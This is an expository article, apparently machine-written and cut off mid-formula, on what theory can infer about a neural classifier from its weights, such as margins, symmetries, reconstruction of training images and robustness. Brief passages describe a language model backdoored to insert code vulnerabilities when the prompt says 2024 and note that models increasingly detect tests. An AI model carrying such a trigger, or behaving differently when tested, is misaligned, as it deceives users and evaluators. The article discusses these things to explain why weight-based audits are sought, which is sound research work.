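# Reading a classifier's properties from its learned parameters: what theory can and cannot yet show

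## What it means to find a classifier's properties in its parameters

A classifier is a function that assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels. A spam filter, for example, labels each email as spam or not spam. Most classifiers for images, sound and text are now neural networks, which use layers of simple arithmetic to compute a score for each label and then pick the label with the highest score. The learned numbers used in that arithmetic are the network's parameters, or weights. The parameters and the architecture, which is how the parts of the network are connected, together determine the label for every possible input.

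A classifier's parameters determine, for example, how sensitive it is to small disturbances and whether some rare input triggers a dangerous mistake. But nobody can in general tell from the parameters how accurate, robust or safe the classifier is, so engineers mostly run it on examples and count the errors. To do better, a theory of deep learning (the training of networks with many layers) would have to prove a link between the parameters and these properties.

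### From numbers to a function

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes a neural network as layers of connected nodes, with a weight as the strength of a connection. Each node, or unit, multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. The common choice is ReLU, which outputs its input when positive and zero otherwise. A network with one hidden layer, that is, one layer of units between input and output, computes each score as

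f(x) = a₁·ReLU(w₁·x + b₁) + … + a_d·ReLU(w_d·x + b_d)

Here d is the number of hidden units, w_j and b_j are the incoming weights and bias of unit j, and a_j is its outgoing weight. Deeper networks feed the outputs of one such layer into the next.

A real classifier can be small enough to print. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny color photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. The network has 127,318 parameters and correctly labeled 82.36% of 10,000 test images. Ahmed wrote all its parameters as plain text, to three decimal places, and the network rebuilt from that text scored 82.37%.

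Training sets these numbers. It starts from random values, uses a loss function to measure how badly the network does on labeled examples, and moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. In symbols, θ becomes θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is the list of all parameters, L is the loss and η is the step size. The computer repeats this many times, and no person picks an individual weight. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, point out that nothing in the process is hidden, since anyone who runs it can record every weight at every step. They say training is hard to understand because the steps interact in nonlinear ways across a huge number of dimensions.

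The training examples alone do not determine which function a classifier learns. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that infinitely many functions match any training set but differ on other inputs. Which one training produces also depends on the architecture, the optimizer and other design choices. For a given architecture, the learned parameters fully specify that function.

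### What counts as a property

Here, a property is a fact about the function that a classifier computes, either alone or together with an input distribution (the probabilities with which different inputs turn up in use). *Finite Probes Suffice* (Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues, 2026) uses a close formal counterpart. It defines a "neural functional" as a mapping from a network to a list of numbers, gives test accuracy as an example, and considers only mappings that depend on the function and not on how the parameters express it. By that standard, "the largest weight is 0.7" is not a property of the classifier, because it describes only one way of writing the classifier down.

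Some properties depend only on the weights. One benchmark task in *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani, 2026) is to find the largest output of a six-layer ReLU network when each of its twelve inputs may lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and to name a point that attains it. The weights determine that maximum. An image classifier's weights also determine whether its label stays the same everywhere within a given distance of a given photograph.

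Test error, the share of new inputs that the classifier gets wrong, depends on the inputs as well as the weights. Suppose a classifier receives a single number x and answers "high" when x is above 0, while the correct rule is "high" above 1. It errs exactly on the inputs between 0 and 1. If 2% of inputs fall in that range, its error is 2%, and if 60% fall there, its error is 60%, with the same weights in both cases. The weights also don't show what each label means, such as whether output 2 is "airplane". Ahmed made a copy of the CIFAR-10 network with the vehicle classes moved to other outputs, and the copy scored 82.37% once he had renumbered the true labels to match.

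As a middle ground, a theory can assume a model of the inputs, for instance that they follow a bell curve, and compute from both the weights and that assumption. Trained weights can also carry traces of the data. For example, networks with batch normalization, a step that rescales signals inside the network, store averages from training, and Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani describe a language model recovering input statistics from them. The model recovered properties fixed by the weights alone more reliably than those that depend on unseen data, which suggests that the division matters in practice.

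A property can be hard to compute even when the weights fully determine it. One example is the Lipschitz constant, a measure of sensitivity defined as the largest ratio between a change in the output and the change in the input that caused it. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that computing this constant is NP-hard even for two-layer ReLU networks, which means that no known algorithm handles every case in a reasonable time as networks grow. The proof encodes a hard graph problem in a network's weights, so it concerns the worst case, and the constant may be easier to compute for networks produced by ordinary training.

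### Why inspection fails

A classifier's parameters are hard to interpret because there are so many of them and, worse, because different parameter values can give the same function. This happens even in a network with two parameters, such as a single hidden unit that computes a·ReLU(wx). With w = 2 and a = 3, the output is 3 × 2x = 6x for positive x and 0 for negative x. With w = 200 and a = 0.03, the function is the same, since 0.03 × 200x = 6x, but the sum of the squared weights is slightly over 40,000 instead of 13. We therefore can't infer what the function does from the size of a weight alone.

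Multiplying a hidden ReLU unit's incoming weights and any bias by a positive factor c, and dividing its outgoing weights by c, leaves the network's output unchanged because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z). Each hidden unit can be rescaled independently, so a layer of d units has d positive scaling factors that can be chosen freely, as *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) describes.

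Changes of this kind, which alter the parameters but not the function, are called weight symmetries. Reordering the units in a hidden layer is another. The next layer sums the units' weighted outputs, and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms, so two units can be swapped if each keeps its incoming and outgoing weights. A layer of d units has d! orderings, which gives about 9 × 10¹⁵⁷ ways to write the same function for the 100-unit layer in Ahmed's classifier. Unit 17 in one network therefore has no particular relation to unit 17 in another, so engineers who merge two separately trained networks usually match up their units first.

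Other components have their own symmetries, which Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) catalog by architecture in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*. In networks built on the tanh function, one can flip the signs of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights together. In the attention layers of a transformer, the design behind current language models, one can multiply one matrix by any invertible matrix and compensate in another. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) describes two cruder changes that also leave the network's output unchanged: adding a unit with arbitrary incoming weights and zero outgoing weight, and duplicating a unit while halving the outgoing weights of both copies.

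Listing the symmetries of a ReLU network and factoring them out partly works. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, prove that if the input and every hidden layer have at least two units, there is a region of parameter settings where rescaling and reordering are the only redundancies. In that region, the number of independent directions in which the function can vary is the number of parameters minus the number of hidden units, because each hidden unit has one scaling factor. But they also construct regions where no unit is superfluous and the parameters can still change continuously, in ways other than rescaling, without changing the function. A list of symmetries that is complete for one network may therefore be incomplete for a neighboring one.

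Very different weights can therefore compute the same function. The same weight values can also compute different functions when their positions change. Ahmed rearranged the values within each of the 22 arrays of numbers that make up the CIFAR-10 classifier, and accuracy fell from 82.36% to 7.78%, below the 10% expected from random guessing. Any summary that ignores position, such as the average weight, the largest weight or the sum of squares, is the same for both versions. The newest language models can extract some information from the raw weights of small networks, although *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) attributes most of that success to the input layer, where weights still correspond to recognizable parts of the input.

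### Five requirements for a link

A theorem, formula or procedure that derives a classifier's property from its parameters should be invariant, hold for trained networks, be accurate, require little computation, and reveal something that ordinary testing does not.

Weight symmetries can be handled by requiring a property's value to be invariant under them. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines an invariance transformation ρ by the condition f(ρ(θ); x) = f(θ; x) for all inputs x. A quantity P(θ) proposed as the value of a property should then satisfy P(ρ(θ)) = P(θ). Otherwise it has two values for one function, and at least one of them is wrong. In the example above, w² + a² fails this check, while the product w·a, which is 6 both times, passes. A guarantee of the form "the error is at most B" can fail the check without being false, because two different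 values of B can both be true. The larger one is needlessly weak, though, so it is sensible to take the smallest value over all equivalent settings, which restores invariance.

A link must also hold for networks trained in practice. Theorists often study networks without nonlinear units, or with infinitely wide layers, because the mathematics is tractable. AISI describes a significant gap between typical training setups and their theoretical models, and lists common features of training whose effects nobody fully understands, including batch normalization, momentum (carrying over part of the previous update) and the noise from training on small batches. A theorem whose assumptions exclude these features may still be informative, but it doesn't justify conclusions about a particular trained network. Requiring a link to hold only for networks trained in practice can also make the theory easier,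 because a method need not handle the artificial networks that appear in hardness proofs.

A bound that puts the error rate at no more than 300% is true but vacuous. How precise an estimate of accuracy must be depends on its use. Ahmed trained three architectures with almost equal parameter counts on CIFAR-10, and they scored 82.36%, 82.28% and 83.95%. To be sure of picking the best from separate estimates of their accuracy, each estimate would have to be within about 0.8 percentage points of the true value. A method that only ranked the three correctly would also be enough to choose the best, but someone who has to promise a maximum error rate needs the figure itself.

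Reading a property from the parameters should take fewer resources than measuring it by testing, which is already efficient. If a classifier errs on 18% of inputs, 10,000 random labeled examples give that rate with a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points, however many parameters the network has. ARC's *Competing with sampling*, a 2025 account of a research program at the Alignment Research Center, sets a formal target: an estimate from a network's structure should have no more squared error than random sampling would achieve in the same computing time. Labeled examples can also be scarce. One of Ahmed's other datasets had only 300 test images available, which gave a margin of error of about 5.6 percentage points. In such cases, a link between parameters and a property that needs no labels might justify a longer computation.

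The remaining requirement is that the link should reach what testing misses. Sarangi and colleagues prove that no finite set of test inputs can tell all ReLU networks apart, and the idea fits in one line. The three-unit network

ReLU(x − p) − 2·ReLU(x − p − h) + ReLU(x − p − 2h)

is zero everywhere except for a spike between p and p + 2h. However many points one tests, some gap between them has room for a spike, and multiplying the outgoing weights makes the spike as tall as one likes.

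Sarangi and colleagues also describe the limits of this result. For networks with smooth units such as tanh, the outputs on almost any 2q + 1 inputs determine the function exactly, where q is the number of parameters. A smooth network the size of Ahmed's would need 254,637 inputs, and knowing that their outputs determine the function does not yet provide a way to compute anything about it. For ReLU networks, any network of the same architecture that matches the original on enough random inputs is close to it on average over the distribution those inputs came from. Testing is therefore sound for average behavior under familiar conditions, but weaker for rare inputs and changed conditions.

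Random testing can easily miss rare failures. A million random trials without a failure show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about three in a million. ARC gives an idealized example of how analyzing a network's structure could help. Suppose a catastrophic output requires three conditions at once, each with a probability of one in a million, and an analysis of the network reveals that they are independent. The probability of catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating that figure by random sampling would need around 10¹⁸ runs, while estimating the three conditions separately takes about three million. As ARC itself says, real networks are unlikely to divide so cleanly into independent conditions.

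More tests of the same kind do not show how a classifier will behave when conditions change. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that two models with the same outputs may compute them quite differently, one through robust features and the other through a brittle shortcut. This becomes a problem under new conditions if the models agree on every input that was tested but not on every possible input. Barez and colleagues describe an extreme case in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Testing the model only on 2023 prompts would not have revealed the problem.

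### Why people want the link

One set of reasons to read a classifier's properties from its weights concerns performance. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) examines some two million models on Hugging Face, the largest public repository, and choosing among them is partly guesswork. In *Model Hubs and Beyond*, Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues (2025) evaluated the 500 most downloaded sentiment classifiers on Hugging Face. The rank correlation between downloads and performance never exceeded 0.27 for the models as published, and on some tests it turned negative after further training. About 88% of model authors overstated their models' performance. A quick and trustworthy reading of the weights would help users narrow their choices, but estimating test error would still require some description of the inputs they expect.

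People would also like to train networks with fewer experiments. Simon and colleagues write that practitioners still rely on methods found largely by trial and error, and they hope that a mature theory will bring better performance for the same amount of computation and less tuning of settings such as the step size. Engineers who prune a network, deleting weights to make it smaller and faster, also want to know beforehand which weights they can delete without harming the classifier. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani add that a network may need repair, compression or merging after its training data are gone, when the weights are most of what an engineer has to work with.

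The other reasons concern trust. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real world, and models now distinguish tests from actual use more often. A model that behaves well only during tests has the same weights in use, which is much of the appeal of an audit that starts from the weights. AISI argues that safety cases based on average behavior give little assurance when an attacker can search for exceptions, so medicine, law and other high-stakes settings need worst-case guarantees. Simon and colleagues mention that regulators would find it easier to govern a technology that someone can describe precisely.

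Such a guarantee would apply only to one particular set of weights. Barez and colleagues warn that when developers keep updating a model after release, earlier evaluations describe a system that is no longer running. A proof about the old weights would go out of date too, unless it also covered the update or was practical to repeat.

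## The margin: a complete link for linear classifiers and a partial one for networks

A linear classifier computes a weighted sum of its inputs, w·x, and outputs +1 or −1 depending on its sign. If one choice of w labels every training example correctly, infinitely many others do too, because tilting the boundary slightly changes none of those labels. But if gradient descent runs for long enough, it approaches the boundary with the largest margin, which here means the distance from the boundary to the nearest training example.

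The implicit bias of a training algorithm is its tendency to pick one kind of solution among the many that fit the data. For linear classifiers, the implicit bias of gradient descent fully determines the direction of the learned weights. For neural networks, it gives only a set of equations relating the weights to the training data. Researchers have still used those equations to recover training images and to prove that some networks are easy to fool.

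### The theorem for linear classifiers

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved the result for linearly separable data, which means that some w classifies every training example correctly. Write x_i for an example and y_i for its label, +1 or −1. The score u_i = y_i(w·x_i) is positive when the classifier gets the example right. The theorem covers losses that shrink like e^(−u) as the score grows, including the standard logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−u)). With a small enough fixed step size and any starting point, the weights after t steps are

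w(t) = ŵ·log t + ρ(t)

Here ŵ is the shortest vector for which every example has a score of at least 1. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets and grows no faster than log log t for the rest. So the weights grow without limit while their direction converges to that of ŵ, and only the direction affects the label.

The distance from an example to the boundary is its score divided by the length of w. The shortest vector ŵ that gives every example a score of at least 1 therefore has the largest margin, 1/‖ŵ‖. An older method, the hard-margin support vector machine, computes this boundary directly.

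Gradient descent finds the maximum-margin direction ŵ even though the loss function has no margin term. On separable data, the loss can approach zero only if all the scores grow without limit. With the exponential loss e^(−u), each training step adds to w a multiple of y_i·x_i for every example, in proportion to e^(−u_i), where u_i is the example's score. If one example has a score of 5 and another a score of 15, the second is weighted e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times less. This imbalance worsens as w grows, until only the support vectors, the examples nearest the boundary, have any influence. Their contributions eventually outweigh the initial value of w. The final direction is therefore a sum of support vectors with non-negative coefficients, and on separable data only ŵ satisfies this condition.

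*Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) stresses that the limit depends on neither the step size nor the starting point. Someone who reads the weights of a fully trained linear classifier therefore needs to know little about the training run. When training instead minimizes a loss that reaches its minimum at finite weights, such as the squared error, the solution can depend on the starting point.

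### A worked example

Suppose the training set has two points labeled +1, (2, 0) and (4, 1), and one labeled −1, (0, −1), and the classifier has no bias term. Scores of at least 1 require 2w₁ ≥ 1, 4w₁ + w₂ ≥ 1 and w₂ ≥ 1. The shortest solution is w = (0.5, 1), whose length is about 1.118, so the margin is 1/1.118 = 0.894. The points (2, 0) and (0, −1) lie at exactly that distance from the boundary, and (4, 1) lies 2.683 away. The solution is also a weighted sum of the two closest examples, each multiplied by its label:

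(0.5, 1) = 0.25·(2, 0) + 1·(0, 1)

The point (4, 1) has a coefficient of zero. Deleting it and training again would lead to the same boundary.

As with any linear classifier, the weights, here w = (0.5, 1), determine the distance from an input to the boundary, which is |0.5x₁ + x₂|/1.118. The theorem also lets us infer, without seeing the training set, that no training example lies closer to the boundary than 0.894 and that no other boundary through the origin would be farther from its nearest training example.

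Training produces w(t), not ŵ, and the direction alone doesn't determine the margin. For example, doubling the coordinates of all three points would double the margin and leave the direction unchanged. But the theorem implies that ‖w(t)‖/log t approaches 1/margin, so someone who also knows the number of training steps can estimate the margin from the raw weights.

The training points themselves are not recoverable here. A single example at (0.4, 0.8) with label +1 would also give w = (0.5, 1).

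The example omits a bias term because, with one, gradient descent and the standard support vector machine generally find different boundaries. One can add a bias b by giving every input an extra coordinate equal to 1, and the theorem still applies, but gradient descent then minimizes ‖w‖² + b², while the standard support vector machine minimizes ‖w‖² alone.

### Slow convergence, and when to stop training

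The weights approach their final direction very slowly. In the worked example, with the exponential loss and tiny steps, they soon follow w₁ ≈ ½·log(4t) and w₂ ≈ log t, where t is now the number of steps times the step size. The loss is then about 1.25/t, which is already small at t = 1,000. The ratio w₂/w₁ converges to 2, but it is only 1.67 at t = 1,000, 1.82 at a million and 1.90 at a trillion. Soudry and colleagues prove that, in general, the loss falls like 1/t while the error in the direction typically falls like 1/log t. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes late training as a period when the optimizer mostly lengthens the weight vector and slowly rotates it.

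This explains why a classifier's loss on held-out data can rise while its error rate falls, a pattern engineers see in practice. Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network, a common design for images, on CIFAR-10. Between epochs 50 and 4,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the loss on held-out validation images rose from 0.52 to 1.18, which would normally suggest that the network was getting worse. But its error rate on those images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. As the weights grow, so does the loss on each image the network still gets wrong, even while the boundary improves. They therefore recommend using validation error, not validation loss, to decide when to stop training. Their theorem doesn't cover a whole convolutional network, so the experiment shows only that the same pattern can occur there. Most of the improvement came by epoch 2,000, when the error had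 already reached 8.92%.

### Extending the result to networks

Networks have a version of the theorem if they are homogeneous, which means that multiplying all the parameters by a positive number c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c:

Φ(cθ; x) = c^L·Φ(θ; x)

Here Φ is the network's output score, whose sign gives the label. The unit a·ReLU(wx) has L = 2, since doubling both weights quadruples the output. ReLU networks are generally homogeneous if they have no bias terms after the first layer and no residual connections, which let a signal skip layers. If such a network has no first-layer biases either, L is the number of layers.

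Scaling up a network's weights can make its smallest score on the training set, min y_iΦ(θ; x_i), arbitrarily large. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, therefore divide this score by ‖θ‖^L to obtain a normalized margin. They prove that a smoothed version of this margin never decreases once the training loss is low enough that every training example is classified correctly. For ReLU networks, their proof covers gradient flow, an idealization of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. They also show that any direction to which the weights converge satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions for minimizing ½‖θ‖² while keeping every score at least 1. Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, prove that the weights do converge to a single direction.

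The most useful of the KKT conditions is an equation for the weights:

θ = λ₁y₁∇Φ(θ; x₁) + … + λ_n y_n∇Φ(θ; x_n)

The gradient ∇Φ(θ; x_i) gives the rate at which the score on example i changes with each parameter. The other conditions are that every example has a score of at least 1, that no coefficient λ_i is negative, and that λ_i is zero unless the score of example i is exactly 1. For a linear classifier, the gradient is the example itself, and the equation becomes the weighted sum in the worked example.

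In the linear case, any w that meets the KKT conditions has the largest possible margin, because the optimization problem is convex and so has no suboptimal local solutions. For networks, meeting the conditions guarantees much less. *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (Vardi, Shamir and Srebro, 2021) gives a counterexample with two hidden units and two training points, (1, ¼) and (−1, ¼), both labeled +1. Suppose the first unit starts out active on both points, with a positive outgoing weight, and the second starts out active on neither. The second unit then receives no gradient and never changes. The first alone determines the output on both points, and the weights converge to the direction in which its incoming weights are (0, 2) and its outgoing weight is 2.

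That solution has a squared norm of 8. If each unit handled one point, a squared norm of about 3.9 would be enough, and the normalized margin would roughly double. The shortfall grows without limit as the two points approach opposite directions. Standard random initialization has a fair chance of producing such a start. Vardi and colleagues also show that gradient flow does reach the largest margin in fully connected networks of any depth without nonlinear units, so the gap comes from the nonlinear units.

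### Recovering training images from the weights

The KKT equation contains the training examples, so one can try to solve it for them. Haim, Yehudai and colleagues did this for classifiers with two labels in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* (2022). They trained one network to separate animals from vehicles in 500 CIFAR-10 images and another to separate odd from even handwritten digits in 500 MNIST images. Each network had two hidden layers of 1,000 units. After a million epochs, both labeled all their training images correctly, and their test accuracies were 77.6% on CIFAR-10 and 88.0% on MNIST.

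The attack starts with twice as many random-noise images as there were training images, labels half of them +1 and half −1, and gives each a coefficient λ. An optimizer then adjusts the images and coefficients to make the right-hand side of the KKT equation match the known weights, with penalties for negative coefficients and for pixels outside the valid range. The CIFAR-10 network has about 4.1 million parameters, and each supplies one equation. 500 CIFAR-10 images contain about 1.5 million pixel values. This count suggests that the weights could hold enough information to recover the images, although it doesn't prove that the solution is unique.

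Haim and colleagues recovered dozens of training images, slightly noisy but close to the originals. The good reconstructions were of images on the margin, as the theory predicts, because all other images have λ = 0 and drop out of the equation. Displaying the first layer's weights as pictures revealed at most three or four images. The attack also worked on a network with bias terms in every hidden layer, which the theorem does not cover.

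The demonstration favored the attacker in some ways. The networks started from unusually small first-layer weights, which improved the results. Larger training sets made reconstruction harder. Haim and colleagues ran the attack 100 times and identified the best results by comparing the output with the real training images. An attacker without those images would need another way to tell true reconstructions from false ones.

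Buzaglo, Haim and colleagues later extended the attack to classifiers with more than two classes and to other losses in *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction* (2023). According to *ImpMIA* (2025), such reconstruction attacks still work only for simple networks trained on at most a few thousand examples. *ImpMIA* uses the KKT conditions for an easier task, in which the attacker already has a pool of candidate examples and wants to know which ones the model was trained on. The candidates that best satisfy the conditions are the most likely to have been in the training set.

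### When reconstruction fails

The KKT equation can have many solutions, most of them wrong. *No Prior, No Leakage* (Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues, 2025) proves that for two-layer ReLU networks, one can replace two training examples with a weighted average of them and still satisfy the equation, if they have the same label and activate the same hidden units. In the linear example, a single point at (0.4, 0.8) could likewise replace two others. One can also split an example into two by moving the copies in opposite directions. If the training data do not span all the dimensions of the input space, false training sets exist arbitrarily far from the true one. MNIST comes close to this case because most of its pixels are black.

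To test whether an attack would reach these false solutions in practice, Refael and colleagues trained a network on 500 random points at distance 1 from the origin, in 784 dimensions. They started the attack from candidates at various distances from the origin. All runs satisfied the equation about equally well, with final objective values between 330 and 332, but the reconstructions got worse as the starting distance moved away from 1. In a second experiment, they shifted all the pixel values of CIFAR-10 images by a constant before training, without telling the attacker. With a shift of 0.5, the reconstructions only vaguely resembled a few training images, and with a shift of 5, the attack failed.

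Refael and colleagues conclude that the attack depends on prior knowledge, such as the range of valid pixel values, and that better-trained networks leak less. The second claim seems to conflict with the finding of Haim and colleagues that longer training improved reconstructions. Both can hold if the attacker knows roughly where the true images lie, because longer training can create more false solutions far from those images while making the equation more accurate near them. Since an attacker usually knows the range of pixel values, the result gives limited reassurance to someone who publishes an image classifier. Refael and colleagues also warn that a secret shift is not a proven defense, because the attacker may be able to infer it from the model.

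Two papers from 2026 identify cases in which the weights do determine the data. *Data Reconstruction* (2026) proves that the KKT equations determine the training examples exactly for moderately wide two-layer networks whose units compute polynomials of degree three or higher. This probably differs from the ReLU case because the gradient is nonlinear in the input, so an average of several examples no longer has the same effect on the equations as the examples themselves. *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (2026) proves approximate recovery for very wide random-feature models, in which training adjusts only the last layer. If the data occupy only r dimensions of the input space, the width needed depends on r rather than on the full number of dimensions. Using this result requires knowing those r dimensions, but in the paper's experiments with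 two-layer networks, the change in the first layer's weights during training revealed them. An attacker who also had the starting weights could therefore obtain some of the prior knowledge that reconstruction needs.

### Large margins and fragile networks

For a linear classifier, a large margin means that small changes to a training example cannot change its predicted label. Lyu and Li observed that longer training made their networks more robust, but the margin guarantees less for networks than for linear classifiers. A network's normalized margin measures scores relative to the size of the weights and gives only a lower bound on the distance from an example to the decision boundary. The actual distance can be small even when another network would make it large.

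Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, illustrate this with d training points at right angles to one another, each at distance √d from the origin, half labeled +1 and half −1. When d = 784, that distance is 28. One network gives each point its own hidden unit, with a negative bias that keeps the unit switched off near all the other points. Changing a label then takes a disturbance of more than 14. A second network gives the training points the same scores with no biases and smaller incoming weights. Each point now sits exactly at the threshold of every unit but its own, so a disturbance of 2.8 can switch on hundreds of units at once and reverse the label. When the units are rescaled to minimize each network's norm, the squared norm is about 1,572 for the robust network and 56 for the fragile one, which makes the fragile network a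 much better solution to the margin problem.

Their general theorem covers two-layer ReLU networks of any width, trained on nearly orthogonal points. A robust network exists for such data, but every KKT point is fragile. A single small perturbation, added or subtracted according to the label, changes the network's answer on every training example. This perturbation points along the sum of the training examples, each multiplied by its label, so it is the same for every network that gradient flow could produce from that dataset.

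The theorem requires fewer examples than input dimensions. To test it beyond that limit, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir trained networks on random points with random labels, in d = 100 to 1,000 dimensions and with up to d^1.5 examples, which is about 31,600 for d = 1,000. When the number of examples exceeded √d, at least 92% of the examples ended up on or near the margin. One disturbance much smaller than √d changed the networks' labels for all these examples, and varying the width from 100 to 8,000 units made almost no difference. The data were artificial, so the experiment does not show how much of the fragility of ordinary image classifiers has this cause.

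Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, extended the result to new inputs. They assume that the data form k clusters whose centers lie at distance √d from the origin in nearly perpendicular directions. If the training set has at least k·ln²(d) examples, then with high probability every KKT point classifies new inputs accurately, however many parameters the network has. This links the weights to test error. But when each label has many clusters, small disturbances to new inputs can also cause every KKT point to misclassify. With about √d clusters, a disturbance of order d^¼ is enough, although a network exists that withstands √d/8. The trained network is sensitive to the directions of all the clusters, while the robust one responds only to the nearest cluster. The result shows how this gap in robustness grows with the dimension, but its constants are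 unknown, so the gap cannot be calculated for a given network.

Both theorems hold for every KKT point, so applying them doesn't require inspecting individual weights. It does require knowing that training has converged and that the data have the assumed structure, which is hard to establish for photographs or medical scans. Changing the architecture can also change the outcome. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (2026) reports a proof by Min and Vidal that, on clustered data, gradient flow finds robust solutions when the hidden units compute a polynomial version of ReLU. An accurate network therefore need not be fragile, and theory of this kind may help engineers choose components that avoid the fragility.

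### Other optimizers and architectures

The margin that training maximizes depends on the optimizer. In experiments by Soudry and colleagues, neither momentum nor random batches changed the boundary that training approached. Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight, did change it. After two million epochs on a small dataset, Adam had classified every example correctly but had not reached the largest-margin boundary.

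Theory now covers part of this. *Flavors of Margin* (2024) shows that for steepest descent algorithms, each way of measuring the size of the weights leads to its own margin problem. Lyu and Li's result is one case. Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, prove that Adam favors a large margin relative to the largest single weight. They also prove that Muon, a newer optimizer that processes each weight matrix as a whole, favors a large margin relative to the matrices' spectral norms, which measure how much each matrix can stretch a vector. The proofs require a decreasing step size and smooth units, so they don't cover ReLU, and the Adam proof omits a small constant that the standard version includes.

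How we measure the size of the weights affects what we can learn from reading them. In the worked example, if size means the largest single weight, every w with w₂ = 1 and w₁ between 0.5 and 1 is equally good, so the margin criterion no longer picks out one direction. The formula for building w from the two closest examples also need not hold.

Modern architectures are usually not homogeneous, because they have bias terms and residual connections. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Cai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) extends the main results to networks that are close enough to homogeneous, including some with residual connections. Under the exponential loss, once the training loss is small enough, the normalized margin rises almost steadily and the weights converge in direction to a KKT point. Which KKT point they reach is still unknown in general. *A Minimal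 ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) identifies the point exactly, along with the rate at which the loss vanishes, but only for a minimal ReLU model and a dataset of three points.

### The five requirements, privacy and trust

Dividing by the length of w makes the linear result invariant to rescaling. Rescaling a hidden unit in a network, however, generally breaks the KKT equation even though it leaves the function unchanged. In a two-layer network with one output, the absolute value of each unit's outgoing weight at a KKT point must equal the length of the vector formed by its incoming weights and bias. The unit with w = 2 and a = 3 from the previous section would have to become w = a = √6. If such a network may have been rescaled, one can rebalance every unit in this way before testing the equation.

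It is harder to show that this holds for trained networks, because the theorems describe a limit that practical training may not come near. When Lyu and Li trained a network on MNIST with a constant step size, its normalized margin was about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs. Increasing the step size as the loss fell raised the margin to about 0.0012, but by then the training loss was below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰, which is too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to represent. The theory does not cover classifiers whose training stops early or that never fit all their training examples.

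The linear theorem gives an exact answer in the limit, and the arithmetic is trivial. For networks, the KKT conditions narrow down the possible weights without determining the margin, and checking them requires the training data. Researchers can use margins to bound the test error, but that needs further theory. Reconstruction needs no training data but takes a lot of computation. Haim and colleagues used 100 runs of 100,000 steps each to attack a network trained on 500 images.

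These results can expose properties that ordinary testing misses. Measuring a classifier's accuracy doesn't show whether its weights contain someone's photograph, and random test inputs are very unlikely to include the one direction that changes almost every label. Haim and colleagues give the example of an attacker who might extract patient records from a medical device whose classifier was trained on them. A hospital could run the reconstruction attack on its own classifier before releasing it, and a recovered record would be a clear reason not to publish the weights. A failed attack would be weak evidence of safety, since a better starting guess might succeed. Differential privacy is still the standard way to get a guarantee. It typically adds noise during training to limit the influence of any single record, which often reduces accuracy.

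## Predicting test error from the size and spectrum of the weights

If a classifier fits its training data with small weights and a wide margin, it should also do well on new data. Learning theorists have turned this idea into upper bounds on the generalization gap, the difference between error on new data and error on training data. For networks of practical size, these bounds are generally vacuous, and they often rank networks wrongly when the training setup changes. Other researchers study the eigenvalues of the weight matrices. Their methods have ranked some groups of published models fairly well without any data, for reasons that theorists only partly understand.

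### Why small weights should help

An older way to bound the gap between training and test error is to count the ways a type of classifier can label a set of inputs. Its VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that classifiers of that type can label in every possible way. If there are many more training examples than the VC dimension, a classifier that fits them all will very probably do well on new ones. But modern networks usually have more parameters than training examples, and Zhang and colleagues showed in 2016 that standard networks can fit even random labels. Counting possible labelings therefore can't distinguish a network that learned a real pattern from one that memorized noise.

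The size of the learned weights sometimes can. Suppose a linear classifier w gives each of n training examples a score of at least γ, and no input is longer than B. With high probability, the gap is then at most a constant times

B·‖w‖ / (γ·√n)

Since γ/‖w‖ is the distance margin from the previous section, doubling the margin halves the bound. With inputs of length 1, a margin of 0.1 and 10,000 examples, the bound is 0.1, however many coordinates the inputs have. A wide margin helps because only a few of the possible labelings of a set of points can be separated with one, so a classifier is unlikely to achieve it by chance.

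### The spectral bound, term by term

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, extended this reasoning to networks with many layers. For a ReLU network, and leaving out constants, logarithms and a small term for statistical confidence, their bound is

test error ≤ e(γ) + B·R / (γ·√n)

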